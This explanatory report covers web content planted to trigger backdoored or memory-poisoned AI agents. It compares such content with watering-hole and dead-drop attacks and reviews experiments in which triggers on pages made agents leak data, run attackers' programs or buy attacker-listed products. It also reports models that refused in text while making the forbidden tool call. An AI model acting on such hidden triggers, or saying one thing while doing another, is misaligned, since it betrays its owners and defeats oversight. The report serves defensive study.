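# Web Content Planted to Activate Compromised AI Agents

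## What is activation content, and when is an agent compromised?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read web pages, run commands or send messages. An agent that usually does its job can carry a hidden rule that makes it do something its owner never asked for when a particular feature appears in what it reads. Security researchers call that feature a trigger. Activation content is content that contains a trigger and that someone has placed where such an agent may read it, for example on a public web page. The adversary needs no access to the owner's systems and simply waits for the agent to fetch the page, much as the attackers in a watering-hole attack infect a website that their intended victims already visit.

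The threat therefore requires both a rule inside the agent and a web page that triggers it. It differs from indirect prompt injection, a better-known problem in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content and an agent obeys them. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists indirect prompt injection and models with intentionally placed backdoors as separate risks. The two risks require different evidence and different repairs, and a defence against one can miss the other entirely.

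### How an agent reads a web page

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, opens pages and runs the other tools the model calls, then returns the results to the model. It also assembles the text the model receives, keeps the agent's memory and supplies passwords. The text the model has available at a given moment is its context.

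Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how a model retrieves web pages. Suppose a user asks for recent articles on some subject and an analysis of the best one. The model requests a web search, and a list of results enters its context. It then requests the page for a promising result, and the service retrieves the page's text and adds it to the context. An average page takes up about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The model then uses everything in its context to write an answer or call another tool.

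In this example, a search engine ranked the page and the model chose it, without the user naming it. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include addresses from search results. In the tool's newer version, the model can write code that filters a page before the text reaches the context, but the text that remains still enters the context alongside the owner's instructions.

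The underlying problem is that generative models combine the channels for data and instructions. As NIST (2025) observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, someone who controls the data can therefore affect what the system does. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe this formally in *Malice in Agentland*. An agent follows a policy, which maps an observation to a probability for each possible action. The observation includes web pages and tool results along with the user's request, so a stranger's page can affect the agent's next action.

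### Where a hidden rule can sit

An agent is compromised if it already carries a hidden conditional rule when it opens the page. The rule can be in several places.

The rule may be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A rule learned into the weights is a backdoor in the strict sense. The original developer is in the best position to put one there, but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that people who contaminate training data, fine-tune a model or redistribute an altered copy can do it too. Every copy of the affected model contains the backdoor. Clearing the conversation does not remove it, and it may persist through further training.

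The rule can also be stored outside the weights, as a dormant rule. Many assistants keep notes about their users between sessions, and many look up documents in a store and add them to the context. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes experiments in which outside content caused assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to save a fabricated memory. The memory could influence later sessions after the original content was gone. The model itself had not changed, so comparing its weights with the developer's original would not reveal the problem. A dormant rule lasts only as long as the store that holds it, but if several agents share the store, they can all pick it up.

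Dormant rules can also be stored in configuration files and add-ons. Agents read instruction files when they start, and their owners install plugins, or "skills", to extend what they can do. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a malicious skill can write into those instruction files, and the effect then outlasts the session and usually the skill's removal. The agent cannot tell which entries the user wrote and which the skill inserted. Matsuoka also lists the templates and settings packaged with a model, which can alter its prompts without changing its weights.

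*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) divides the places where a dormant rule can be stored more finely: the current session's context, long-term memory, skills that the agent wrote for itself, files, and scheduled or external triggers. A rule in the last group can be far removed from the model, since a timer can fire without the agent. The current session's context is a borderline case, because text that an agent reads once and loses when the session ends does not make it compromised in the sense used here. Matsuoka offers a workable two-part test. An implant is latent if it changes how the system will behave under some future condition while staying inactive under ordinary observation, and durable if clearing the current context does not remove it. A compromised agent carries an implant that is both latent and durable.

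A repair has to address whichever part of the agent was compromised. Wiping the memory won't remove a backdoor in the model, and a poisoned memory will remain even if the model is replaced with a fresh copy.

### The conditional policy

Wherever the rule sits, the same formula describes the resulting behaviour. Matsuoka writes it as a policy with two branches. With *s* as shorthand for the situation in which the agent acts, the policy is:

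$$
p_{\theta}(a \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1,\\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0.
\end{cases}
$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent produces *a*, which may be a piece of text or an action in the outside world. The vertical bar means "given", and *s* bundles four inputs:

- *x* is the current conversational input, such as the user's request;
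- *e* is the state of the environment, including tool descriptions and any documents the agent has retrieved;
- *m* is persistent memory or configuration;
- *h* is the state of the harness and the policy it applies.

The subscript θ stands for the model's weights. The trigger predicate *T* tests those four inputs and equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The agent follows the malicious policy, *p*<sub>mal</sub>, if *T* is 1, and the ordinary policy, *p*<sub>benign</sub>, if it is 0. In an agent with a backdoor, these two branches are encoded mainly in θ. In an agent with a dormant rule, the weights are unaltered and *m*, *e* or *h* produces the same split.

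A fetched web page enters the formula through *e*, the only term an outsider with a web page controls directly, so the outsider needs a rule to be in place already. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for studying these attacks, likewise allows the trigger to arrive partway through a task, in a plan, a retrieved memory or a tool's output, and a fetched web page is one such output.

Boisvert and colleagues use a simpler version that is easier to test, in which the agent turns malicious whenever a trigger *t* appears anywhere in its observation *o*. Matsuoka's version covers more cases because *T* can depend on several inputs together. For example, a rule might require both a certain kind of page and a certain tool, so the same page would activate an installation of a model with the tool but not one without it.

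Both versions are idealised. The branches contain probabilities, so a compromised agent may meet its trigger and still fail to do what the attacker wanted. Experiments therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test tasks in which the agent performs the attacker's action. A real rule may also fire by accident. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the ordinary branch to stay useful and accidental activation to stay low. The definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, in NIST's taxonomy requires the trigger to be rare in normal use so that users don't grow suspicious. Months of good service show how the agent behaves when *T* equals 0, but may give a defender no information about the other branch.

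### A trigger is not an instruction

An invented example can help distinguish activation content from prompt injection. An office uses an agent to order lunch on Fridays. The agent searches for nearby restaurants, opens their menus and places an order within a budget. In this example, the agent misbehaves by adding a lemon cake that nobody wanted.

Suppose first that a restaurant hides a request in its menu page, asking any visiting agent to add the cake. This is indirect prompt injection. An agent with no hidden rule may ignore the request, or it may comply because the request is in its context along with the office's own instructions. Either way, the page has to contain the request, so someone who inspects everything the agent received can find a sentence that doesn't belong on a menu.

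Now suppose that some weeks ago the agent picked up a hidden rule to add a cake whenever a menu has a certain unremarkable feature. The page has that feature but contains no requests. The compromised agent orders the cake, while agents without the rule read the same page and order only lunch. Someone inspecting the page line by line would find only a menu, because the instruction is in the agent.

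| What the page contains | Agent without the hidden rule | Agent with the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary menu | Orders lunch | Orders lunch |
| A hidden request for the cake | May add the cake | May add the cake, by obeying the request |
| The trigger only | Orders lunch | Probably adds the cake |
| The request and the trigger | May add the cake | Probably adds the cake, for either reason |

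The hidden request leaves *T* at 0, so the ordinary branch still applies. The new text in *e* makes the cake more likely under *p*<sub>benign</sub> because the agent's normal policy is to be helpful and it has mistaken the restaurant's request for a legitimate one. The trigger, by contrast, changes which branch applies. A model that has learned to resist instructions in web pages may therefore still act on a trigger, because the page with the trigger contains no instruction to resist.

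A prompt injection can target any agent that reads the page, but activation content works only on an agent that already has the rule. Matsuoka distinguishes the implant from the trigger, which may do nothing on its own. The author of activation content must know the trigger but need not have planted the rule, because triggers can leak and other people can rediscover them.

None of this shows in the office's log, which in both versions contains a fetched menu followed by an order for cake. Matsuoka similarly observes that in serious attacks, backdoors, dormant rules and passing injections can all leave the same trace of tool calls, so investigators need other evidence to tell them apart.

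A single page can be a prompt injection for one agent and the source of a backdoor in another. Developers often train a cheaper agent on recordings of a stronger one at work on websites. In one threat model from Boisvert and colleagues, an attacker controls a page that the stronger agent visits during the recording, and puts an injected instruction and a trigger on it. The stronger agent obeys the instruction, and the recording goes into the training data. The cheaper agent learns to associate the trigger with the bad action, and from then on the trigger alone is enough to cause that action.

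Memory allows a similar progression without any training. One piece of content can leave a dormant rule in an agent's memory, and another can activate it later. If a single page does both in one visit, Matsuoka considers the case closer to ordinary injection, since nothing was dormant beforehand. "Activation content" and "prompt injection" therefore describe what a page does to a particular agent, and the same text can be activation content for one agent and prompt injection for another.

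### What a chat test leaves open

Questioning a model in a chat window before giving it tools cannot rule out a compromise. In terms of the formula, a chat window supplies a different *e*, *m* and *h*, typically with no retrieved pages, an empty memory and nothing to operate. If the trigger depends on any of these, *T* stays at 0 throughout the test. A dormant rule in a memory store or an add-on is absent from the test altogether. Matsuoka concludes that a chat test cannot certify the same model inside another harness. The possible harm is also greater outside the chat window, because a malicious branch that produces only odd text in a chat can delete files once the harness gives the model a command line.

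Models with no known hidden rule also behave differently once they have tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The 10% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in all five models but did not close it.

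The versions with tools also named the tools, so some of that gap may come from the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this objection with paired tests that held prompts and policies fixed. The models' safety behaviour still changed when executable tools were added. Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that a model could refuse a request in its written answer and make the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. The study still found 219 such cases when the system prompt included explicit safety instructions.

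These experiments involved harmful requests from users and no planted backdoors, and stronger models have appeared since. They show that a verbal refusal is weak evidence about how a model will act, even when nobody has tampered with it. A compromised agent is harder to test, because the tester has to reproduce the memory, add-ons and tools of the real installation and also find the trigger by chance.

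## What did watering-hole attacks do, and how far does the comparison hold?

A watering-hole attack usually has five stages. The attackers choose websites that their targets already visit, break into those sites, filter the visitors, deliver something harmful to those who pass the filter, and then withdraw or move elsewhere. Since 2012, security companies have publicly documented how precise these attacks were, how long they lasted and how investigators found them. Planting activation content resembles the first stage more than the later ones. Its delivery is more like a dead drop, an older espionage technique.

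### VOHO and its numbers

The name comes from RSA, a US security company. In July 2012, *Lions at the Watering Hole* (Gragido, 2012) announced that RSA's researchers had found a campaign they called VOHO. The attackers had altered legitimate websites that mainly served people in Massachusetts and around Washington, DC, probably after stealing the passwords used to upload files to them. RSA withheld the sites' names, but Krebs on Security (2012) identified five from visitor logs that Google had cached. The five belonged to the Carter Center, Prince George's County in Maryland, a Massachusetts bank, the National Democratic Institute and the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

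A visitor to one of these sites saw the usual page, but code the attackers had added also sent the browser to a second hacked site, about curling in Toronto, which hosted the attack itself. Scripts there checked whether the machine ran Windows and Internet Explorer. *The VOHO Campaign*, a set of slides by Elisan, one of RSA's investigators, reports that the scripts also looked for three brands of antivirus software and any of eight language settings. The site then tried to exploit a flaw in the visitor's software, at first a Windows flaw that had no patch yet (a "zero-day"). From 16 to 18 July the attackers used a Java flaw that Oracle had patched less than a month earlier. A successful attack installed Gh0st RAT, a program that gives an outsider remote control of a computer, including its webcam and microphone.

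RSA's full report followed in September. In the passage that Krebs on Security quotes, RSA counted 32,160 individual machines that the hacked sites had redirected to the exploit server. Of these, 3,934 (12%) downloaded the exploit files, which RSA treated as a sign that the attack had succeeded. Gragido told the journalist Lemos (2012), in *Government Agencies, Utilities Among Targets of ‘VOHO’ Cyber-Spy Attacks*, that such attacks typically succeed on 5 to 10% of machines.

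Published counts of the affected organisations range from 731 to more than 4,000. The highest figure is in Gragido's July post, which drew on an initial analysis of the server logs. RSA's September report gave 731 for almost the same number of hosts, and Elisan's later slides repeat that figure. Lemos wrote that the attackers had compromised nearly 1,000 organisations, which is hard to reconcile with RSA's report because the 731 already include every identified organisation with a redirected machine, whether or not the machine downloaded anything. Lemos's figure may come from RSA's attempt to notify about 1,000 victims, which Elisan mentions. The best-supported count is therefore 731 organisations exposed, with an unknown and probably smaller number infected.

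Even that figure is little help in estimating how many of the intended victims the attackers reached. Internet providers were the largest group in Elisan's breakdown of compromises by industry, and an address at a provider often belongs to a household or a small firm. The filter checked only a visitor's software and language, so any targeting came from the attackers' choice of sites. Gragido described the approach to Lemos as casting a wide net. RSA could not establish what the attackers wanted, and *Faulty Attribution Analysis by RSA's VOHO Report Negates Its Findings* (Carr, 2012) disputes its account of who they were.

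### Two policy websites, 2012 and 2013

In December 2012 attackers used the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, to exploit a zero-day in Internet Explorer. The security blogger eromang found a copy of the malicious page, dated 7 December, in Google's cache (*Department of Labor Watering Hole Campaign Review*). It targeted browsers set to simplified Chinese, Taiwanese Mandarin or American English. By around 20 December the attackers had added Japanese, Russian and Korean.

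The same exploit turned up on the website of a Brisbane importer of second-hand Japanese engines, which diplomats were unlikely to visit. The attackers used this badly maintained site only to store the exploit. Its logs showed that visits to the exploit had come by way of Global Business Network, a consultancy whose clients were a more plausible target, and that the attackers had tested that route themselves.

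The next spring, attackers altered a US Department of Labor website, the Site Exposure Matrices, which covers toxic substances at nuclear facilities. They seemed to be targeting Department of Energy employees who worked on nuclear weapons. Their code tried to exploit only Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, but it collected information about every visitor's computer, including its antivirus software and its versions of Flash and Java.

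The attackers had left the collected data open to anyone who found the right web folders, and eromang used it to reconstruct the campaign. The Department of Labor's site was the ninth. The first, a health organisation's site in Cambodia, had been sending visitors' details since 15 March 2013, more than six weeks before the public reports of 1 May. The others included the site of a French foreign-policy institute, a guide to elections and a product catalogue of the defence company Thales. The attackers used some sites for weeks and others for a day or less.

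The attackers continued the campaign after it became public. By 3 May they had replaced a dead server and were collecting data from the elections site again. Investigators first thought the exploit used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in January, the one used against the Council on Foreign Relations. They needed two days to recognise that the flaw was new.

### From software flaws to account permissions

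APT29, a group that security companies link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, has used watering holes repeatedly in recent years. Google's threat analysts have moderate confidence that it ran a series of attacks from Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024 (Lecigne, *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*). The attacks used flaws that already had patches, first against older iPhone software and later against three versions of Chrome on Android.

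AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29*, from August 2025, describes a campaign that relied on tricking visitors rather than on a software flaw. Hacked websites sent about 10% of their visitors, chosen at random, to imitations of a security check by the internet company Cloudflare. The attackers then tried to lead these visitors into Microsoft's device-code sign-in, which lets someone approve a new device, such as a television without a keyboard, by entering a short code. In this case the new device belonged to the attackers, so a visitor who approved it would have given them access to the account.

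The random choice made the attack harder to reproduce, since anyone checking a suspect site would usually see nothing wrong. It was also a poor way to reach a particular person, such as a diplomat, because it selected 10% of visitors regardless of their value as targets. Amazon called the campaign opportunistic.

The best-documented case of 2026 was larger. *Poisoned Source*, published in November by the French security company Sekoia, describes attacks on iPhone and Android users through hacked websites, lookalike domains and a hijacked analytics service. *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the investigation began with a malicious script on the site of a Ukrainian gas producer. Further searches led to a US chemical trade association, a Bulgarian military-related organisation and an Australian medical clinic, among others. One lookalike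 domain copied the site of a luxury hotel near the British prime minister's residence.

The analytics service, Plerdy, gave the attackers the widest reach. Thousands of websites, most of them Ukrainian, load its script to measure their traffic, and from 27 August to 3 September that script carried the attackers' code. Sekoia found that this exposed hundreds of sites and their visitors, but gave no count of compromised devices (Mascellino, 2026, *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices*). The code identified a visitor's phone and browser and chose a matching exploit. On some iPhones it could take messages, photos, contacts and stored passwords (The Hacker News, 2026, *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits*). Every flaw it used already had a patch, so up-to-date phones were safe from these exploits.

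Sekoia attributed the campaign to APT29 with moderate to high confidence, but could not tell how selective it was meant to be. The attackers may have wanted to reach visitors to particular sites, or planned to infect every unpatched phone they could and sort through the data afterwards. The choice of sites gives some support to the first explanation, since military sites attract useful visitors and Sekoia suspected, with low confidence, that sites such as the clinic's served to reach specific people. But the 2026 code took any cookies in the browser, which fits the second explanation better, whereas the 2024 campaign, as Mascellino notes, had contained a filter for particular websites. A watering hole's choice of sites is therefore only partial evidence of whom its operators wanted to reach.

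### How investigators found the sites

Most of these discoveries began with something the attackers had added around a page. Amazon found the domains behind the fake security checks through a search it had built for the kind of servers APT29 uses. Sekoia started from a suspicious script. Open logs and unprotected folders revealed much of the rest. All of these clues came from moving a visitor from a trusted site to an attack server.

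Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues, in *Catching Predators at Watering Holes* (2016), tried to find such sites systematically. Their system, Eyeson, watches a website that an organisation's employees often visit and learns how much it normally changes. It doesn't read the page. It examines only the headers of the web requests that a visit sets off, such as the requests for images and scripts, and notes the values of several features, including domain names, file names and types of content. At visit *n*, it calculates a change score:

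$$
R_n = \sum_{j=1}^{m} N_j
$$

Here *m* is the number of features and *N*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of values of feature *j* that do not appear in the site's history. A familiar page that loads one new image might score 1. Eyeson raises an alert if the score falls outside the range expected from earlier visits to the site. On the website of one US think tank, an ordinary visit scored 1 and a visit during a compromise scored 39, because the page had begun to contact an unfamiliar domain and download new types of file.

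The researchers first tested Eyeson on archived copies of 14 known watering holes. At a 95% confidence level it missed none of the compromised visits but wrongly flagged 19.4% of the clean ones. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team found the compromised copies by searching for published signs of attack, such as malicious domain names. A watering hole that left no such signs could not have been in the test.

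Eyeson was then run on about 61,000 websites from a company's traffic logs and 178 likely targets picked by hand. Most of the data came from the Internet Archive, whose stored copies made it possible to replay visits from 2010 to 2015. Eyeson flagged 1.7 million of the 14 million copies. Blacklists, malware scanners and manual checks confirmed a compromise in 4.1% of the flagged copies, across about 3,200 sites.

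Criminals also hack websites at random, so deciding whether a compromised site is a watering hole means working out what the attackers intended. The team could send only 30 candidates to an industry partner. The partner and other organisations analysed 20 of them in three months and confirmed seven as watering holes. A search for known signs of earlier campaigns found ten more. These 17 were a large addition to the 29 cases that were public at the time, but finding them took a great deal of human work.

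Some of the new cases had lasted for months. A script on a Chinese press-freedom group's site collected visitors' names and other personal details from services where they were already logged in, without installing malware. None of the antivirus products in one scan recognised the script, and it stayed on the site until the researchers' findings became public. A scan can also miss a watering hole because of where it is run from. A crawler saw nothing suspicious on a Canadian software company's site when it visited from university addresses, but the site served it spying code after the team moved it to a supercomputing centre in San Diego.

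Eyeson detects a change only if it alters the web requests, so it misses edits inside an existing page that don't make the browser fetch something new. This weakness matters for agents, but Alrwais and colleagues considered it minor because an attacker who put everything inside the page would have to keep returning to the hacked site to adjust or pause the attack, risking exposure each time. They also suggested tracking the size of the responses.

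### The dead drop

In espionage, a dead drop is a hiding place where one person leaves a message for another without meeting. In computer security, it is a public page from which malware already installed on a machine reads its instructions. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the "dead drop resolver", a post on a legitimate web service that contains the address of the malware's control server. The attackers can switch servers by changing the post, and the infected machine appears to be visiting a popular website.

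The security company ESET described an example in 2017. Turla, an espionage group, had used a hacked website to offer visitors a malicious Firefox extension. Once installed, the extension searched the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's Instagram account. One comment, which looked like an ordinary fan's, contained the address of the control server in disguised form. Reading the comment had no effect on computers without the extension.

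Turla's operation used the hacked website as a watering hole, where a clean browser could acquire the extension, and the Instagram comment as a dead drop, useful only to browsers that already had the extension. Activation content is like the comment because it works only on agents that are already compromised.

### The comparison, stage by stage

The three techniques differ at each stage as follows.

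| Stage | Watering hole | Dead drop | Activation content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a page | One that the targets already visit | One that the malware is programmed to check | One that a compromised agent may retrieve |
| Get onto it | Usually by hacking the site or one of its suppliers | Often with an ordinary user account | By either means |
| Filter visitors | Added code checks their software, language or address | Only the malware recognises the message | Only the hidden rule responds to the trigger |
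| Deliver | An exploit or a deceptive request | An instruction or a server address | A trigger, possibly with no instruction |
| Withdraw | Stop, or move to new servers | Delete or replace the message | Remove the content, or leave it |

The watering-hole comparison holds fairly well at the first stage. Turla's extension checked a predetermined photo, but an agent often finds its pages through a search, so the adversary has to guess where it will go, as VOHO's operators guessed about office workers in Boston. An agent's visits may be harder to predict. A watering hole depends on people returning to the same bank and trade association sites for years, whereas an agent may open a page only once, for one task.

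Activation content can be easier to plant than the code used in a watering-hole attack. VOHO's operators needed access that let them change a site's code, and they probably stole passwords to get it. An attacker planting activation content only has to put text or another feature where an agent will read it, and many sites publish what their users write. A site owner who looks for signs of a break-in may find none, because the attacker could have posted the content as an ordinary user.

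At a watering hole, the attackers' code on the website must inspect each visitor, and investigators can collect and study that code, as eromang did. In the conditional policy described earlier, the trigger predicate *T* does the filtering inside the agent, so the page can be identical for everyone. This gives defenders one advantage, because the crawler that saw nothing from a university address would receive the same activation content as the victim, provided the page's author had not added a second filter. Defenders would still have difficulty recognising that content, as with the restaurant menu.

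The two attacks also differ in what determines the share of visitors affected. VOHO succeeded on 12% of redirected machines because roughly that many ran software it could exploit. With activation content, the share is the proportion of visiting agents that carry the rule, multiplied by the probability that the rule works when triggered. If half the agents that read a page had a rule that worked 80% of the time, the page would affect 40% of them. For most pages and most rules, the proportion of agents carrying the rule may be close to zero. It could be large if an adversary had put a backdoor into a widely used model, much as the hijacking of one analytics script exposed hundreds of websites at once.

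The watering-hole comparison fails on how the compromise is delivered. In a watering-hole attack, an exploit compromises a clean machine during the visit, installing software or stealing data. Activation content only triggers a rule planted in the agent earlier, perhaps months before and by another route. Investigators who trace the harm to the page have found the trigger but still have to find the original compromise. Cleaning the page leaves the agent vulnerable to any other page with the same trigger.

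Other attacks on agents resemble watering holes more closely. The fake security checks of 2025 persuaded people to approve something they should have refused, without exploiting any flaw in their computers. The nearest equivalent to these for agents is indirect prompt injection. The experiments in *Hidden in Memory*, in which outside content made assistants save a false memory, come closer still to VOHO, because reading a page alters an agent that was not already compromised. A later page that activates the saved memory would correspond to the dead drop.

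An attack without an exploit lacks most of the clues that led investigators to watering holes, because the page need not send its visitor to a second server or start a download. If the trigger were part of the page's existing text, it would add nothing to Eyeson's change score. The reason Alrwais and colleagues gave for not worrying about such edits is also weaker here, because the harmful behaviour is defined in the agent and the page's author has little to adjust. Tracking a page's size might help on a site that rarely changes, but it would be almost useless on a news site or a forum.

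At the last stage, the operators of watering holes had good reason to keep moving their attack servers, because providers could shut them down once someone noticed them. Amazon isolated the servers it hosted and worked with Cloudflare to disrupt the domains. APT29 then moved to another cloud provider and registered new domains, which Amazon continued to track. Activation content needs no attack server, and few people would have cause to complain about it because it does nothing to ordinary readers. It could stay online until the page's owner rewrote the page. The agent's actions are easier to observe than the content. If the hidden rule makes an agent send files to an outsider, for example, the files must go to some address, and defenders can look for that traffic without knowing which page triggered it.

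## Does content in a web page activate a compromised agent in experiments?

In experiments, triggers placed on web pages have activated backdoors that researchers had trained into open models, and the agents took the action the attacker wanted in more than 90% of test tasks. These models were much smaller than the ones behind today's leading agents. Experiments on leading models have mostly tested false memories, which a later request from the user usually activates.

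A high attack success rate alone does not show that a trigger works. The compromised agent must also behave normally when the trigger is absent, and a clean agent, one without the hidden rule, must ignore the trigger. If the clean agent also misbehaves, the page may simply contain an effective prompt injection.

### The first experiments

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave another. The experiment involved no web pages. By Matsuoka's account, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The team then tried to remove the behaviour using examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour to correct it). None of these methods removed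 it reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the models got better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses.

Hubinger's team installed the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many released models have one. It did show that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) moved the trigger onto the web page in two of three tasks, website navigation and online shopping. In the third, command-line work, the trigger was in the user's instruction. They fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), meaning that they trained them further on examples of a task. When the trigger was on the page, the compromised agent clicked something the attacker had added or bought a product the attacker had listed.

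The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time for every combination of model, task and training method. Success rates were lowest on the command-line task and ranged from 91% to 100% on the two web tasks. In the control tests, the compromised agents never performed the attacker's action without the trigger, and the original models never performed it even when the trigger was present.

The attacker in this experiment had a lot of influence over the training. According to the paper's text, the researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in their main experiments, although one of its tables lists the same results under a ratio of 100%. When they cut the ratio to 20% for one of the models, success on the web tasks stayed at 86% or higher. The actions also differed only modestly from normal work. A shopping agent already buys things, so the backdoor only had to change which product it chose.

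### A harmless-looking page and a data leak

Boisvert and colleagues tested a more serious action, in which the agent sends a user's private information or current goal to the attacker's server. Their *Malice in Agentland* considers three ways for an attacker to get the backdoor into the agent:

- supplying contaminated recordings of agents at work, which a developer uses as training data;
- releasing a model that already has a backdoor, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data;
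- controlling a page or tool that a stronger agent uses during recording, as described earlier.

The team used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and uses tools to look up or change records. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on simulated websites. The team ran 115 τ-Bench retail tasks three times and 165 WebArena tasks twice. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the data-sending tool with the attacker's address.

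Among the results on contaminated recordings, the WebArena result is the closest match to activation content. The agent was trained on about 45,000 steps from browsing sessions. In the poisoned steps, a page contained a harmless-looking trigger and the recorded response leaked the user's goal. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trained agent leaked the goal in 99.1% of the test tasks. The page contained no request, like the restaurant menu with only the trigger.

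These web tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On τ-Bench, where the trigger arrived in a tool's output, the team tested four sizes of the same model family with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose steadily with size, from 33% to 52%. Greater size therefore gave no protection against the attack within this range.

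Attack success was near 100% only for some combinations of trigger, training data and model. With a different kind of trigger and 5% of the web data poisoned, it fell from 98.2% to 8.4%. An attacker who guessed badly could end up with a backdoor that rarely worked.

The compromised agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who monitored only performance would have had no reason to suspect them. Most of the automatic detectors the team tried were little better at catching them. But performance on ordinary tasks in WebArena was poor. With 5% of the data poisoned, agents that almost always leaked data completed only 14% to 16% of their users' tasks. A leak takes one tool call, whereas a typical task takes a long series of correct steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a page can trigger a simple action, but much weaker evidence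 for a complicated one.

The researchers also inserted the trigger into the pages, so every test agent was certain to encounter it. An attacker on the open web would first have to get the agent to visit the page.

### When the trigger is also an instruction

The third route, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, requires no access to the training data. On WebArena, the team recorded a 70-billion-parameter model exploring websites. Some pages contained an injected instruction to leak data, and the model sometimes obeyed. Other copies of the same model then described each recording and discarded the poor ones. The contaminated recordings that passed this check made up 2.3% of the training data for a smaller agent. In the τ-Bench version, where the instruction came from a compromised tool, the share was 5%.

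Before training on the recordings, the smaller agents followed the same injected instruction in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After training, they followed it in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.65% of WebArena tasks.

Unlike in the result with the harmless-looking trigger, the injected instruction here was itself the trigger, so someone inspecting the page could still find it. The experiment did not test the version of this attack described earlier, in which a separate trigger is placed beside the instruction and later works without it.

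An untrained agent obeyed the text 41% of the time, so the text works as an ordinary prompt injection, and the backdoor accounts for at most the increase after training. The WebArena agent completed fewer than 1% of its ordinary tasks before training and about 16% afterwards, so the recordings also taught it how to operate a website. Some of its increased obedience may therefore reflect a general improvement at calling tools. An agent trained on clean recordings would be a fairer comparison than an untrained one.

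### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Developers who download an open model usually train it further for a specific task. If that training erased backdoors, a poisoned model would endanger only people who used it unchanged.

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data removes the backdoor from heavily poisoned models. These models had learned from data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena. The τ-Bench models had acquired the backdoor in retail tasks. After the team trained them on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples of airline bookings and general tool use, attack success on airline tasks stayed above 90%. For WebArena, the team used a clean copy of the same dataset it had poisoned, which should be close to ideal for removing the backdoor, but attack success stayed at 100%.

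Wang and colleagues found much the same in 2024. After clean fine-tuning for the command-line and shopping tasks, attack success was 90% or higher in every case. It made little difference whether the defender knew which layers of the model the attacker had altered.

Under the conditional policy, *T* equals 0 in every clean example because none contains the trigger. Training on these examples improves the ordinary branch, *p*<sub>benign</sub>, but doesn't contradict the malicious one. This would explain why the agents in the Boisvert experiments at first got better at ordinary tasks while the backdoor survived. However, those experiments started with very large amounts of poisoned data, and a backdoor learned from fewer examples may be easier to remove.

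Neither study used reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train agents. Boisvert and colleagues argued that it would probably not help if it rewarded only completed tasks, because a compromised agent still completes them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, training them first on worked examples, then on preferred answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

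The backdoor survived the later training stages. For the largest model and one type of trigger, the measured attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger.

The trigger behind those figures occurred naturally in the user's own request. Hu and colleagues also tested one that an attacker would have to plant in outside text, such as a web page, and with this trigger the final success rate was only 10.5%. Both figures are generous to the attacker, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a page that an agent reads once, the chance per attempt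 is more relevant. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q*, then

$$
P(\text{at least one success in } 32) = 1 - (1 - q)^{32}.
$$

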